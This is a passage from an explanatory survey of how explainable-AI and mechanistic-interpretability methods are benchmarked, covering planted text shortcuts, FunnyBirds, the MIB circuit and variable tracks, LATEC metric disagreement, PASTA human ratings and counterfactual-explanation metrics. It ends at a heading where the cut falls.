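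In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) verified the model's behaviour before scoring any explanations. They made altered copies of some real film reviews and online comments. Each copy contained invented words, written #0 and #1, and those words alone determined its label. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

They planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single invented word gives the label. In the second, the word gives the label only if another invented word is also present. In the third, two invented words, #0 and #1, both appear and their order gives the label. For the two-word shortcuts, they also put single invented words into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the network could not treat every text with an invented word as a special case.

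Two checks then established that the network relied on the shortcut. A network trained on the mixed data had to score close to 100% on new texts with invented words planted in them, and the lowest score was 99.7%. A network trained only on the original texts had to do no better than chance on these new texts, and it scored 50%. Ordinary cues such as "awful" therefore do not predict the planted labels, so the first network must have used the planted words. It may still have reacted to other words, but the test requires only that the planted words rank highest.

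The table shows the share of planted words among the top-ranked words in long film reviews. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and the LSTM is an older type that reads a text word by word. The figures for Integrated Gradients and LIME come from versions that did comparatively well.

| Method | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: word order | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: word order |
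|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.66 | 0.78–0.80 |

The simple gradient is best for BERT, but on the LSTM it finds only about half of the planted words when the shortcut involves two words. Details of the calculation matter as much as the choice of method. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list. The results above treat this list as a vector and use its length, but averaging the entries instead gives at most 0.46 on BERT.

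Bastings and colleagues trained each network only once, so small differences may not replicate. Their evidence that the model relies on the planted shortcut is still much stronger than accuracy alone would provide, because they included a comparison network trained on data without the shortcut.

### Removing parts and measuring the effect

Another remedy is to measure what the model uses instead of assuming it. *FunnyBirds (2023)* contains 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species, each with a particular combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The program can render the same bird without its beak, showing whatever was behind the beak instead of a grey patch. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that the training images also include birds with missing parts, so the altered images are similar to those used in training.

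The importance of a part is the resulting change in the output:

Importance of a part = output for the whole bird − output without the part

Suppose the network's output for the correct species falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the beak is removed and to 0.8 when the tail is removed. The beak's importance is then 0.6 and the tail's is 0.1, so an explanation that ranks the tail above the beak loses points. These values are the annotation, and they describe the network even if it is inaccurate or relies on the wrong part. According to Domeniconi and colleagues, the overall FunnyBirds score is the average of three scores, which measure whether the explanation captures the necessary parts, whether its importance scores correlate with the measured effects, and whether it highlights the right parts when generated for a different species.

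Removing one part at a time can miss parts that the network uses. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the bird, removing either one changes nothing, so both receive an importance of zero although the network uses both. Wilming and colleagues also point out that a measure based on removal is itself a kind of explanation method. The benchmark therefore favours methods that define importance in the same way.

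Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to other kinds of data. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, which left 47 distinguishable species. They turned each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre, so removing a wing changes a stretch of the series. For tabular data, they trained a network on three numerical features and lowered one feature at a time by a hundredth of its range.

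They tested nine methods in total, five or six on each kind of data. The similarity score takes the smaller of the explanation's importance and the measured importance for each feature, then adds these values up. A perfect match scores 1.

| Data | Highest similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Silhouettes | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, 0.380 | LIME, 0.293 |
| Time series | RISE, 0.522 | KernelSHAP, 0.007 |
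| Tables | Gradient, 0.980 | LIME, 0.560 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is reliable on every kind of data. The figures support this, but some of them reflect the design of the test. In the tables, the measured importance is the effect of a very small change in one feature. A gradient measures almost exactly that, so its near-perfect score was almost guaranteed. Integrated Gradients scores lower because it measures something different, comparing the input with an all-zero reference.

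For the silhouettes, changing the metric reverses the ranking. LIME scores 0.932 and Integrated Gradients 0.510 on a measure of how well a heatmap separates relevant from irrelevant regions, where 0.5 is chance. LIME's patches separate the bird from the background, but its low similarity score suggests that it often assigns importance to the wrong part of the bird. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs, treated each of up to 1,251 time points as a separate feature. Its score of 0.007 may be due more to that setting than to Shapley values.

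### From artificial scenes to natural data

Rankings from artificial scenes do not reliably carry over to other data. Grad-CAM came last on the simple questions of CLEVR-XAI, but it generally did best of the seven methods that Saporta and colleagues compared on chest X-rays. Differences in networks, metrics or target sizes could account for the reversal. The X-ray comparison measured agreement with radiologists, which is a test of plausibility, so it does not show that the CLEVR-XAI ranking was wrong about faithfulness. Bastings and colleagues found that the best method changed with the network even when the texts and the planted words stayed the same.

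Miró-Nicolau and colleagues recommend using artificial benchmarks alongside tests on real applications. Clark and colleagues say in *XAI-TRIS* that a benchmark stricter than the real task could lead people to reject a method that suits their purpose. Findings about particular weaknesses probably transfer better than rankings do. For instance, Integrated Gradients has trouble with a black reference image, which is a reason to test several references on any new network.

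Adding a known feature to natural data narrows the gap between artificial and real data. Bastings and colleagues did this with real reviews, and one of the datasets planned for EXACT does it by adding round or irregular artificial lesions to brain scans of healthy adults. Developers can also plant a feature in their own data, confirm that their type of network relies on it, and see which methods find it. However, the planted feature has to resemble the suspected fault. On the LSTM, Gradient × Input found all the single-word shortcuts in the long film reviews, but its score fell to 0.35 when a word counted only if another was present.

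## Comparisons of methods that look inside language models

Heatmaps highlight parts of the input, whereas researchers use mechanistic interpretability to look for the parts of the model that produced the output. Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a small network called an MLP. Activations are the numbers that these components compute for a particular input.

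Some methods identify the components and connections that carry out a task, which together form a circuit. Others search the activations for a variable that a person would recognise, such as whether an addition requires carrying the one. Researchers usually improvised separate tests for each new method. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB* (2025), to replace these tests with a shared set.

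### Tasks, models and paired inputs

MIB has a circuit track and a variable track, with public leaderboards. Both use four tasks:

- completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, a task known as indirect object identification (IOI);
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits;
- answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, which the prompt states;
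- answering multiple-choice science questions from school exams (ARC), in an easy and a challenging set.

Researchers had already studied the first two tasks closely, while the other two were largely new to the field. The variable track adds RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities.

Four of the five models are ordinary language models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. They have 117 million to 8 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. The fifth model comes from a collection called InterpBench and appears only in the circuit track. Its designers trained it to contain a known circuit, so it serves the same purpose as artificial data with a planted feature.

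Every test example has a fixed counterfactual input that differs from it in some way relevant to the task. For the sentence about Mary and John, the counterfactual might have Mary giving the apple, so that the right answer becomes "John". In the variable track, the two inputs differ only in the variable under study and whatever has to change with it.

### How the circuit track scores a method

A method first gives every connection in the model an importance score. The benchmark then keeps a fixed share of the connections, starting with the most important, and replaces the activations on the rest with activations from the paired input. If the kept connections, called the circuit, contain what the task needs, the model should still prefer the original answer.

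The measure of preference, m, is the model's raw score for the original input's correct answer minus its raw score for the paired input's correct answer. A formula puts it on a common scale:

Faithfulness = (m with the circuit kept − m with nothing kept) / (m of the full model − m with nothing kept)

Faithfulness here means the share of one measured behaviour of the full model that the circuit reproduces, a narrower meaning than elsewhere in interpretability research. A value of 1 means that the circuit scores the right answer above the alternatives by the same margin as the full model does.

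The benchmark repeats this for nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the connections, and plots faithfulness against size. Two metrics summarise the curve. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, and lower is better.

This example uses invented numbers and only three sizes plus the full model. Suppose m is 4 for the full model and −4 with nothing kept, so faithfulness is (m + 4) / 8.

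| Share of connections kept | Method A: m | Method A: faithfulness | Method B: m | Method B: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.5 | −4 | 0 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 0.8 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 1 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

For each pair of neighbouring sizes, the area is the average of the two faithfulness values times the distance between the sizes. Adding these areas gives method A a CPR of 0.65 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.92, which is worse than method B's 1.17. But the same calculation on the faithfulness values' distances from 1 gives a CMD of 0.07 for method A and 0.27 for method B, so method A is better by CMD.

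Method B reaches 1.5 because a circuit can leave out components of the full model that push towards the wrong answer. Whether this is an advantage depends on the purpose. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) suggest using CPR to find the parts that make a model perform well, and CMD to explain everything the model does, including its mistakes.

The test resembles the deletion and insertion tests for heatmaps, but it takes replacement values from a real input instead of using grey pixels. This reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but does not remove it, because a mix of activations from two sentences may still be unlike anything the model normally computes.

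### Which methods found the best circuits

The most direct method, activation patching, replaces the value of one component or connection at a time with its value from a second input and records how the output changes. Each replacement needs a separate run, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. A more careful version averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, as Integrated Gradients does for heatmaps. Mask optimisation uses gradient descent to find which parts to keep.

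The table gives CPR scores for some of MIB's baseline methods, as Arad and colleagues reproduce them.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | Challenging science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, connections | 1.20 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 1.85 | 2.08 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 0.98 |
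| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.69 | 0.26 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.87 | 0.26 |

Integrated gradients improved the scores for connections on all eleven combinations of model and task. Mueller and colleagues conclude that this method and mask optimisation perform best, and that choosing connections works better than choosing whole components. The second conclusion has exceptions, such as the colour questions.

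Exact patching did not always beat its approximations. On the IOI task, it scored higher than the best approximation with GPT-2 (2.30 vs. 1.85) but lower with Qwen-2.5 (1.21 vs. 1.63). One likely reason is that components interact, so the ones that matter most individually may not form the best set.

Results on the model with the known circuit do not clearly support these rankings. Methods are scored there by AUROC, which measures how well they distinguish the circuit's connections from the rest. Attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs scored 0.71. A version of plain attribution patching that replaces activations with their average scored 0.78, even though its CMD on IOI with GPT-2 was far worse (0.29 against 0.03). This is only one artificial model, but it is the only one in the track whose correct connections are known.

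### Testing a located variable

In the variable track, researchers first write a simple step-by-step account of how the task could be solved. For addition, the account includes a variable that is 1 if the units digits add to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then test how well a method locates this variable in the model's activations.

Suppose the model is adding 13 and 25, which needs no carry, and the paired input is 17 plus 26, which does. The benchmark runs the model on both inputs, then copies the part of the activations that the method identified as holding the carry from the second run into the first. If the method found the right place, the answer should change from 38 to 48. An answer of 43, the sum for the paired input, would mean that the copied part held much more than the carry. If the answer stays at 38, the copied part did not control the carry. The score is the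 percentage of pairs on which the model gives the predicted answer.

A method usually transforms the activations first, because a variable may be spread over many numbers. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses labelled pairs to learn a rotation of the activations that gathers the variable into a few directions. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope these features will correspond to recognisable concepts. The simplest option is to skip this transformation and choose among the individual numbers, which MIB calls neurons.

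The table shows results for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Continent of a city | Country of a city | Carry the one | Position of the right choice | Answer to the colour question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) | 94 (100) |
| Selected neurons | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) | 86 (100) |
| Selected principal components | 62 (74) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) | 53 (74) | 65 (99) |
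| Selected autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) | 80 (99) |
| Everything at that location | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) | 77 (100) |

DAS scored highest, as might be expected, since it trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmark scores. The comparison between sparse autoencoder features and neurons is more informative because the same procedure selected both, using the same labels. Arad and colleagues list scores for both on twelve combinations of variable and model. Averaged over layers, the autoencoder features scored lower than the neurons on all twelve. At the best layer, they scored one point higher on three and lower on the other nine. For the position of the right choice, the autoencoder features scored 65 at their best layer, below the 68 from copying everything.

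This is good evidence that these autoencoders do not isolate the variables better than neurons do. A differently trained autoencoder might do better. Features could also still help someone who does not know in advance which variable to look for, but the track does not test this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also supports using neurons, finding that circuits built from them can be compact.

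The low scores for carrying are harder to interpret. On Gemma-2, no method exceeded 44 even at its best layer. The methods may have missed the carry variable, or the model may not use one. Arad and colleagues cite Nikankin and colleagues, who describe language models as doing arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". If so, there might be no single carry variable to find. A low score on a radiologist's outline is similarly ambiguous.

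### Hidden test sets and the 2025 shared task

MIB has a public test set and, like the EXACT platform, a private one, so that nobody can tune a method directly on the examples that decide its score. Researchers develop a method on the public data and upload the resulting circuits or transformations, and the organisers compute the private scores. The private IOI sentences contain names and objects that do not appear in the public training or test data. BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on MIB called the *Shared Task* (2025). It also limited entrants to two submissions a week, which made it slow to tune a method by trial and error on the private scores.

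Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined the scores of several existing methods. Their best entry averaged the scores from three versions of attribution patching and a mask method that started from attribution scores. Nikankin and colleagues recalculated each connection's importance on resampled data and dropped connections whose effect switched between helpful and harmful. They also changed how they selected the final connections.

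| Combination | Baseline CPR | Combined methods | Stable connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 1.85 | 2.43 | 1.89 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 1.63 | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.04 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 2.08 | not entered | 2.39 |
| Colour questions, Llama-3.1 | 1.05 | not entered | 1.22 |

The baseline is attribution patching with integrated gradients over inputs. The private test set has only 50 colour questions, so the gain from 1.16 to 1.19 may be due to chance.

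Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, because the best method depended on the metric. Their claim that all the entries roughly matched or beat the strongest baselines is too generous. On the colour questions with Llama-3.1, the stable-connections entry had a CMD of 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for plain attribution patching. A third entry, which scores whole paths through the model, had a CMD of 0.02 on IOI with GPT-2 but 0.57 with Qwen-2.5. The competition did not compare how much computing each method needed, so the tuning budget varied along with the method.

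One team entered the variable track with two extensions of DAS that allow non-linear transformations. On Llama-3.1, one extension raised the average score from 75 to 84 for a city's continent and from 58 to 70 for its country. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough transformation can find a variable that the model does not contain. For instance, it could learn to compute the carry itself from the two units digits. Testing on hidden examples would not detect this, because a transformation that has learned to compute the carry will do so for new numbers too.

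### A new leader in 2026

*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) reported an average score of 5.6 on the circuit leaderboard's private test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its method, MAttr, learns an importance score for every part of the model. At each training step it picks a circuit size at random, partly or wholly replaces the activations of the lower-ranked parts with those from the paired input, and adjusts the scores to increase the model's preference for the right answer. One training run therefore produces a ranking that works at many circuit sizes.

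The training goal is very close to the benchmark's formula, which shows in the size of the score. A curve that never rises above 1 has an area of at most 1, so at least 4.6 of the 5.6 must come from circuits that prefer the right answer more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for having no upper limit, which lets very high values at some sizes hide poor ones at others. They also point out that large circuits dominate the area. Sizes between 50% and 100% take up half of the horizontal axis, and a random ranking scores about 0.25 there because faithfulness must reach 1 once the circuit includes the whole model.

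*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) used the public test set to examine the whole-component circuits that Arora and colleagues had released. Most of MAttr's lead in CPR came from overshooting the full model. MAttr's average CMD over twelve combinations works out at about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for the paper's own method, JuntaLearner. Random rankings score around 0.7 in MIB's results, so by this measure MAttr's circuits resemble the model less than random ones do.

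Vaidyanathan and colleagues are promoting a rival method, but they also report evidence for MAttr. They designed a summary that ignores overshoot and gives small circuits more weight, and it still ranks MAttr above JuntaLearner for faithfulness on MIB. MAttr seems to be a strong method whose score greatly exaggerates its lead. The private test set could not prevent this because it protects against tuning to the examples, and MAttr was tuned to the metric.

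At least one gain in 2026 held on both metrics. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adjusts the gradient estimate to account for curvature. On the public test set, its method had a higher CPR and a lower CMD than two standard versions of attribution patching in five of six settings.

### What takes the place of human annotation

In MIB, nobody labels which components are correct. If a model answers questions by a strange shortcut, a method scores well for finding the components behind that shortcut. Scores in the circuit track are therefore evidence about faithfulness in the broad sense, rather than about how plausible a method's results look.

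People still choose the tasks and the pairs, and they propose the variables in the variable track. But the model's behaviour can contradict a proposed variable, while it can't contradict an outline that a person drew on an image.

No user takes part either. A circuit may contain thousands of connections, and a high CPR does not show that anyone could understand them or use them to predict a mistake. Testing whether such tools help an investigator find a hidden fault requires a separate experiment.

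### One behaviour, several circuits

GPT-2 completes indirect object identification (IOI) sentences using attention heads that copy the right name to the output. Earlier work found backup heads that become active when researchers disable the main ones, so disabling the main heads changes little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups, which would suggest that the backups matter more. When they held later components at their normal values, so that these could not compensate, the main heads had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

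A circuit containing the main heads and one containing the backups might both preserve the behaviour, and MIB's curve does not penalise a method for finding only one of them. The curve also does not show whether the model would stop the behaviour if the circuit were removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by disabling only the circuit. They also subtracted the average damage to other tasks, because removing a part that every task needs would disrupt any behaviour. On four of five tasks, removing the heads that one version of attribution patching ranked highest in Qwen3 disrupted the intended task about as much as the best methods did. On three of the five, however, it damaged the other tasks more than the intended one.

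The circuit a method finds also depends on the researcher's choices. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists the threshold, metric, patching direction and data among these choices, and criticises papers for usually presenting the circuit as a single fixed object. Two methods that find different circuits for the same behaviour may therefore both be right, so little overlap between their circuits is weak evidence against either method.

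## Studies that check the metrics against each other and against people's ratings

On MIB, MAttr led by a wide margin on one metric and seemed worse than random rankings on another. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) looked for such conflicts among heatmap metrics. They applied 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics to images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. Their benchmark, LATEC, uses three datasets and three networks for each type of data, and its release contains about 326,000 heatmaps and 378,000 scores.

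None of the 20 metrics uses annotations. Eleven measure faithfulness, many by removing or altering parts of the input. Six measure robustness, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. The other three measure complexity, and heatmaps score better on them when they concentrate importance on few pixels.

### How much a rank depends on the metric

Scores from different metrics have different units, so Klein and colleagues compare ranks. For each metric, they take a method's median score on every pairing of dataset and network, average those medians and rank the methods from 1 to 17 by that average. The standard deviation of a method's ranks across metrics measures how much the metrics disagree about it. Ranks picked at random would have a standard deviation of about 4.9.

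The table shows faithfulness ranks on images for five methods. IROF is another deletion test. The last two columns are derived from the published ranks on all eleven faithfulness metrics. DeepLIFT SHAP combines DeepLIFT with several reference inputs, and LRP Attention adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | ROAD | IROF | Mean of 11 ranks | Standard deviation |
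|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| LRP Attention | 6 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Occlusion | 15 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 11 | 14 | 16 | 11 | 12.5 | 4.0 |
| LIME | 17 | 17 | 10 | 12 | 14.7 | 2.9 |

LRP Attention ranks first on ROAD and sixteenth on IROF, although both metrics are deletion tests. Its ranks vary more than random ranks would. Layer-wise relevance propagation ranks first on one metric that the table leaves out and between eleventh and sixteenth on the other ten metrics, so a paper that used only that metric could present it as the most faithful method.

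Klein and colleagues also used Levene's test, which compares the spread of two sets of numbers, to check whether a method's ranks varied significantly less than random ranks. For images, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT SHAP and Expected Gradients passed in a large majority of cases. Occlusion, Input × Gradient, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, passed in only about 27%. About 10% would pass by chance at the significance level they chose. But each test used only three to eleven ranks and could easily miss real agreement, so 27% probably underestimates how often the metrics agree.

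A table built on a single metric therefore shows only how the methods rank on that metric, and the order may change under another metric meant to measure the same property. This risk varies by method. LIME's low rank on images, for example, is fairly secure because it scores near the bottom on most of the faithfulness metrics.

Agreement between metrics does not show that they are right. The three complexity metrics almost always agreed, but they rated Grad-CAM's smooth patches as more complex than the scattered pixels of layer-wise relevance propagation. Klein and colleagues find this counterintuitive and attribute it to the formulas, which treat every pixel separately and ignore whether highlighted pixels are next to each other. They recommend new complexity metrics or a return to user studies.

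### What carries over to new data

Within one type of data, the rankings changed little across datasets and networks. The main exceptions were Grad-CAM and its variants, which depend on what a network's last layers represent, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which needs different rules for transformers.

The type of data mattered much more. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank of the 17 methods on images and the best of the 14 methods tested on point clouds. Klein and colleagues note that point clouds have fewer dimensions and that LIME's results on images and scans depend heavily on how the input is cut into patches.

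They advise starting with Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs instead of using one. It was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness, and none of the 18 earlier comparisons they reviewed had tested it. They advise against LIME and KernelSHAP for high-dimensional data and against the Grad-CAM family for three-dimensional scans. No method did well on everything, and Expected Gradients came last for complexity on images.

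### The case against averaging

Averaging a method's ranks across metrics that disagree hides which property the method is good at. LRP Attention's mean rank of 7.5 was slightly better than average, but on individual metrics it often ranked first or nearly last. Someone who cares about what ROAD measures would be better off using the ROAD ranking alone. Klein and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They still calculate mean ranks to make so many results readable, but they also publish the standard deviation and the individual ranks.

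An average also counts similar metrics several times. *DocXEval* (2026), which compares explanations of models that process documents, found that five faithfulness metrics ranked methods similarly, while two others correlated with none of the rest. In a simple average, the five would outweigh the two, whether or not they measured faithfulness better.

LATEC's averages may have a related problem. On the three-dimensional scans, three of the eleven faithfulness metrics rank all 17 methods in the same order, and a complexity metric ranks them in almost exactly the reverse order. These rankings look more like tied scores that the software sorted in a default order than four separate measurements. If so, more than a quarter of the ranks behind each method's faithfulness average on scans are meaningless, and readers could not tell this from the average alone.

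Recent work favours reporting disagreement between metrics. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) argues that an improvement on one family of metrics supports a claim only about the property those metrics measure. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) treats faithfulness as incompletely specified, so researchers have to justify their version of it by the context of use. Few do so. According to *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), which draws on eleven surveys, papers often introduce metrics without saying which property the metrics target and rarely acknowledge that metrics disagree. It is sensible to choose the property first and then report several metrics for it separately.

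### PASTA: 633,000 ratings and a scorer trained on them

None of these comparisons involves the people who read explanations. Mohseni and colleagues compared metric scores with people's ratings on a small scale, for photographs of cats and dogs. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues did so on a much larger scale in a project called PASTA, then trained a network to predict the ratings. They describe the work in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026).

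The test set has 1,000 images, 250 from each of four datasets: everyday scenes, objects and animals, monuments, and a small collection of cats, dogs and cars. Fourteen of the 20 explanation methods produce heatmaps. The other six produce lists of weighted concepts, such as "wheel" and "headlight" for a car. Many methods ran on more than one network, which gave 46 pairings of method and network. Raters saw explanations from 21 of these pairings for each image.

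The raters were 24 people in India, aged 19 to 37, who were trained in deep learning and explanation methods and attended weekly meetings to clear up confusion. Each explanation received ratings from five of them, who answered six questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The total was 633,000 ratings, or about 26,000 per person, and so much repetition may have made the later ratings less careful. Kazmierczak and colleagues also write that each person had to rate 147 explanations, which cannot be the total and may describe one batch.

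They conclude that raters tend to prefer heatmaps to lists of concepts, and perturbation methods such as LIME and SHAP to other methods. They base the second conclusion on how often each method was among a rater's twelve favourites, but the average ratings look different. The table shows the average ratings for the first question, which asked whether the explanation matched how the rater would explain the predicted class. ResNet50 is a convolutional network, ViT-B is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a model trained on images with captions.

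| Method | ResNet50 | ViT-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 3.50 | 2.28 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| EigenCAM | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| SHAP | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.14 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.75 |

FullGrad, a gradient-based method, has the highest average, but only on ResNet50. LIME's three averages have a mean of 2.75, slightly below the overall average of 2.83. SHAP scores higher and varies little between networks, which may be why so many raters listed it among their favourites.

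The preference for heatmaps is also weak in these figures. On the first question, the average over all pairings is 2.83 for heatmaps and 2.84 for lists of concepts. Heatmaps score only about 0.07 points higher on ease of understanding.

The ratings were almost unrelated to faithfulness, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.11 between the first question and four deletion-based measures. As in the study by Mohseni and colleagues, raters could not know what the model had used. Stability had the strongest link with ratings. Heatmaps that changed little when noise was added to the image tended to be rated higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.3.

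The second question asked whether the explanation could be trusted. Its averages are almost identical to those for the first question throughout, so raters apparently trusted an explanation to the extent that they would have given it themselves. They were therefore judging plausibility, even though the question asked about trust.

### How well the scorer predicts ratings

The PASTA scorer uses a model trained on both images and text to turn each explanation into a list of numbers. For a heatmap, the model processes the image with the heatmap laid over it. For a list of concepts, the model processes a sentence made of the 15 most important ones. A small network then combines these numbers with the predicted label and estimates the most common of the five ratings.

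Kazmierczak and colleagues tested the scorer on images and pairings that were not in its training data, although that data could have included the same method on a different network. The table gives rank correlations between the most common human rating and the scores from the version of the scorer that did best on the first question.

| Question | Scorer | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Matches how I would explain the class | 0.50 | 0.84 |
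| Can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Understandable to people of any background | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| Changed after a light alteration of the image | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Changed after a heavy alteration of the image | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The scorer is moderately good at the first two questions and poor at the other four. Its typical error on the first question is about one point on the five-point scale. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because each rater's own vote helped determine the most common rating. Even so, the gap between the scorer and the raters is too wide to support the paper's description of the scorer as a replacement for human feedback. The scorer might still be useful for ranking methods over many images, where some errors would cancel out.

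A check on unfamiliar methods was not fully convincing. An early version of the paper compared the scorer's ranking of three methods with that of an existing benchmark and described the two as consistent. Both ranked Guided Backpropagation worst, but they placed Grad-CAM and RISE in the opposite order.

Kazmierczak and colleagues also used the scorer to change explanations. RISE builds its heatmap from random masks and weights each mask by the model's output for the class. They replaced this weight with a mixture:

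Weight = λ × predicted rating + (1 − λ) × model's output for the class

In one example, raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 and cut a measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. The new heatmap highlighted some regions that the original had not, and omitted some that it had. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that setting λ to 1 ignores the model's behaviour and may not give useful explanations. The scorer cannot prevent this because its input contains nothing about how the model reached its output, so two models that relied on different parts of an image would get the same score for the same heatmap.

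### Counterfactual explanations and seven standard metrics

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For example, a model that classifies mushrooms might have called one edible if its smell had been different. Researchers usually evaluate these explanations with formulas, on the assumption that people prefer small and realistic changes. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) compares seven of these formulas with people's ratings.

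| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features change |
| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness | The average distance from the changed case to its five nearest training examples |
| Diversity | How unrelated the changed features are to one another |
| Oracle score | The product of the probabilities that two separately trained classifiers give to the new outcome |
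| Trust score | The distance to the nearest training examples of any other class, divided by the distance to those of the new class |
| Completeness | How much of the SHAP importance of the top five features belongs to features that change |

The explanations concerned mushrooms (edible or poisonous), obesity levels and heart disease. Liedeker and colleagues selected 85 explanations with a wide range of metric values. They recruited 167 people online, who rated 12 explanations each, so every explanation received about 24 sets of ratings. The five questions covered accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The answers were so closely related that the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

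Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with this quality score, at 0.307, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were below 0.1 in absolute value.

This is partly because the relationships differed between datasets and cancelled out. On the mushroom dataset, sparsity, proximity, closeness and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). On the obesity dataset, diversity, the trust score and completeness had positive correlations (0.37 to 0.52). On the heart disease dataset, no correlation was significant.

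Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted fewer changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive ones for obesity, but this may be the wrong way round. On their scale, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing it before the analysis. If they didn't reverse it, a negative correlation between the ratings and the number of changes means that people preferred more changes. The strength of the correlations is the same either way.

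They then used five types of model to try to predict ratings from all 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics. They measured success with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The best type of model, a random forest, had a mean R² of −0.47, and linear regression had −1.25. In the heart disease example they examine in detail, the best R² was 0.33, with three metrics, and adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

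This is good evidence against using the metrics in place of ratings, but the metrics could still contain useful information. Each dataset had only 25 or 30 explanations, and a model with seven inputs can easily fit noise in so few cases. Liedeker and colleagues calculate that they could reliably detect only large effects, meaning a correlation of at least 0.5 within a dataset. They argue that a weaker relationship would have little practical value, which is reasonable if the aim is to replace raters altogether.

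### Why a trained scorer can do better

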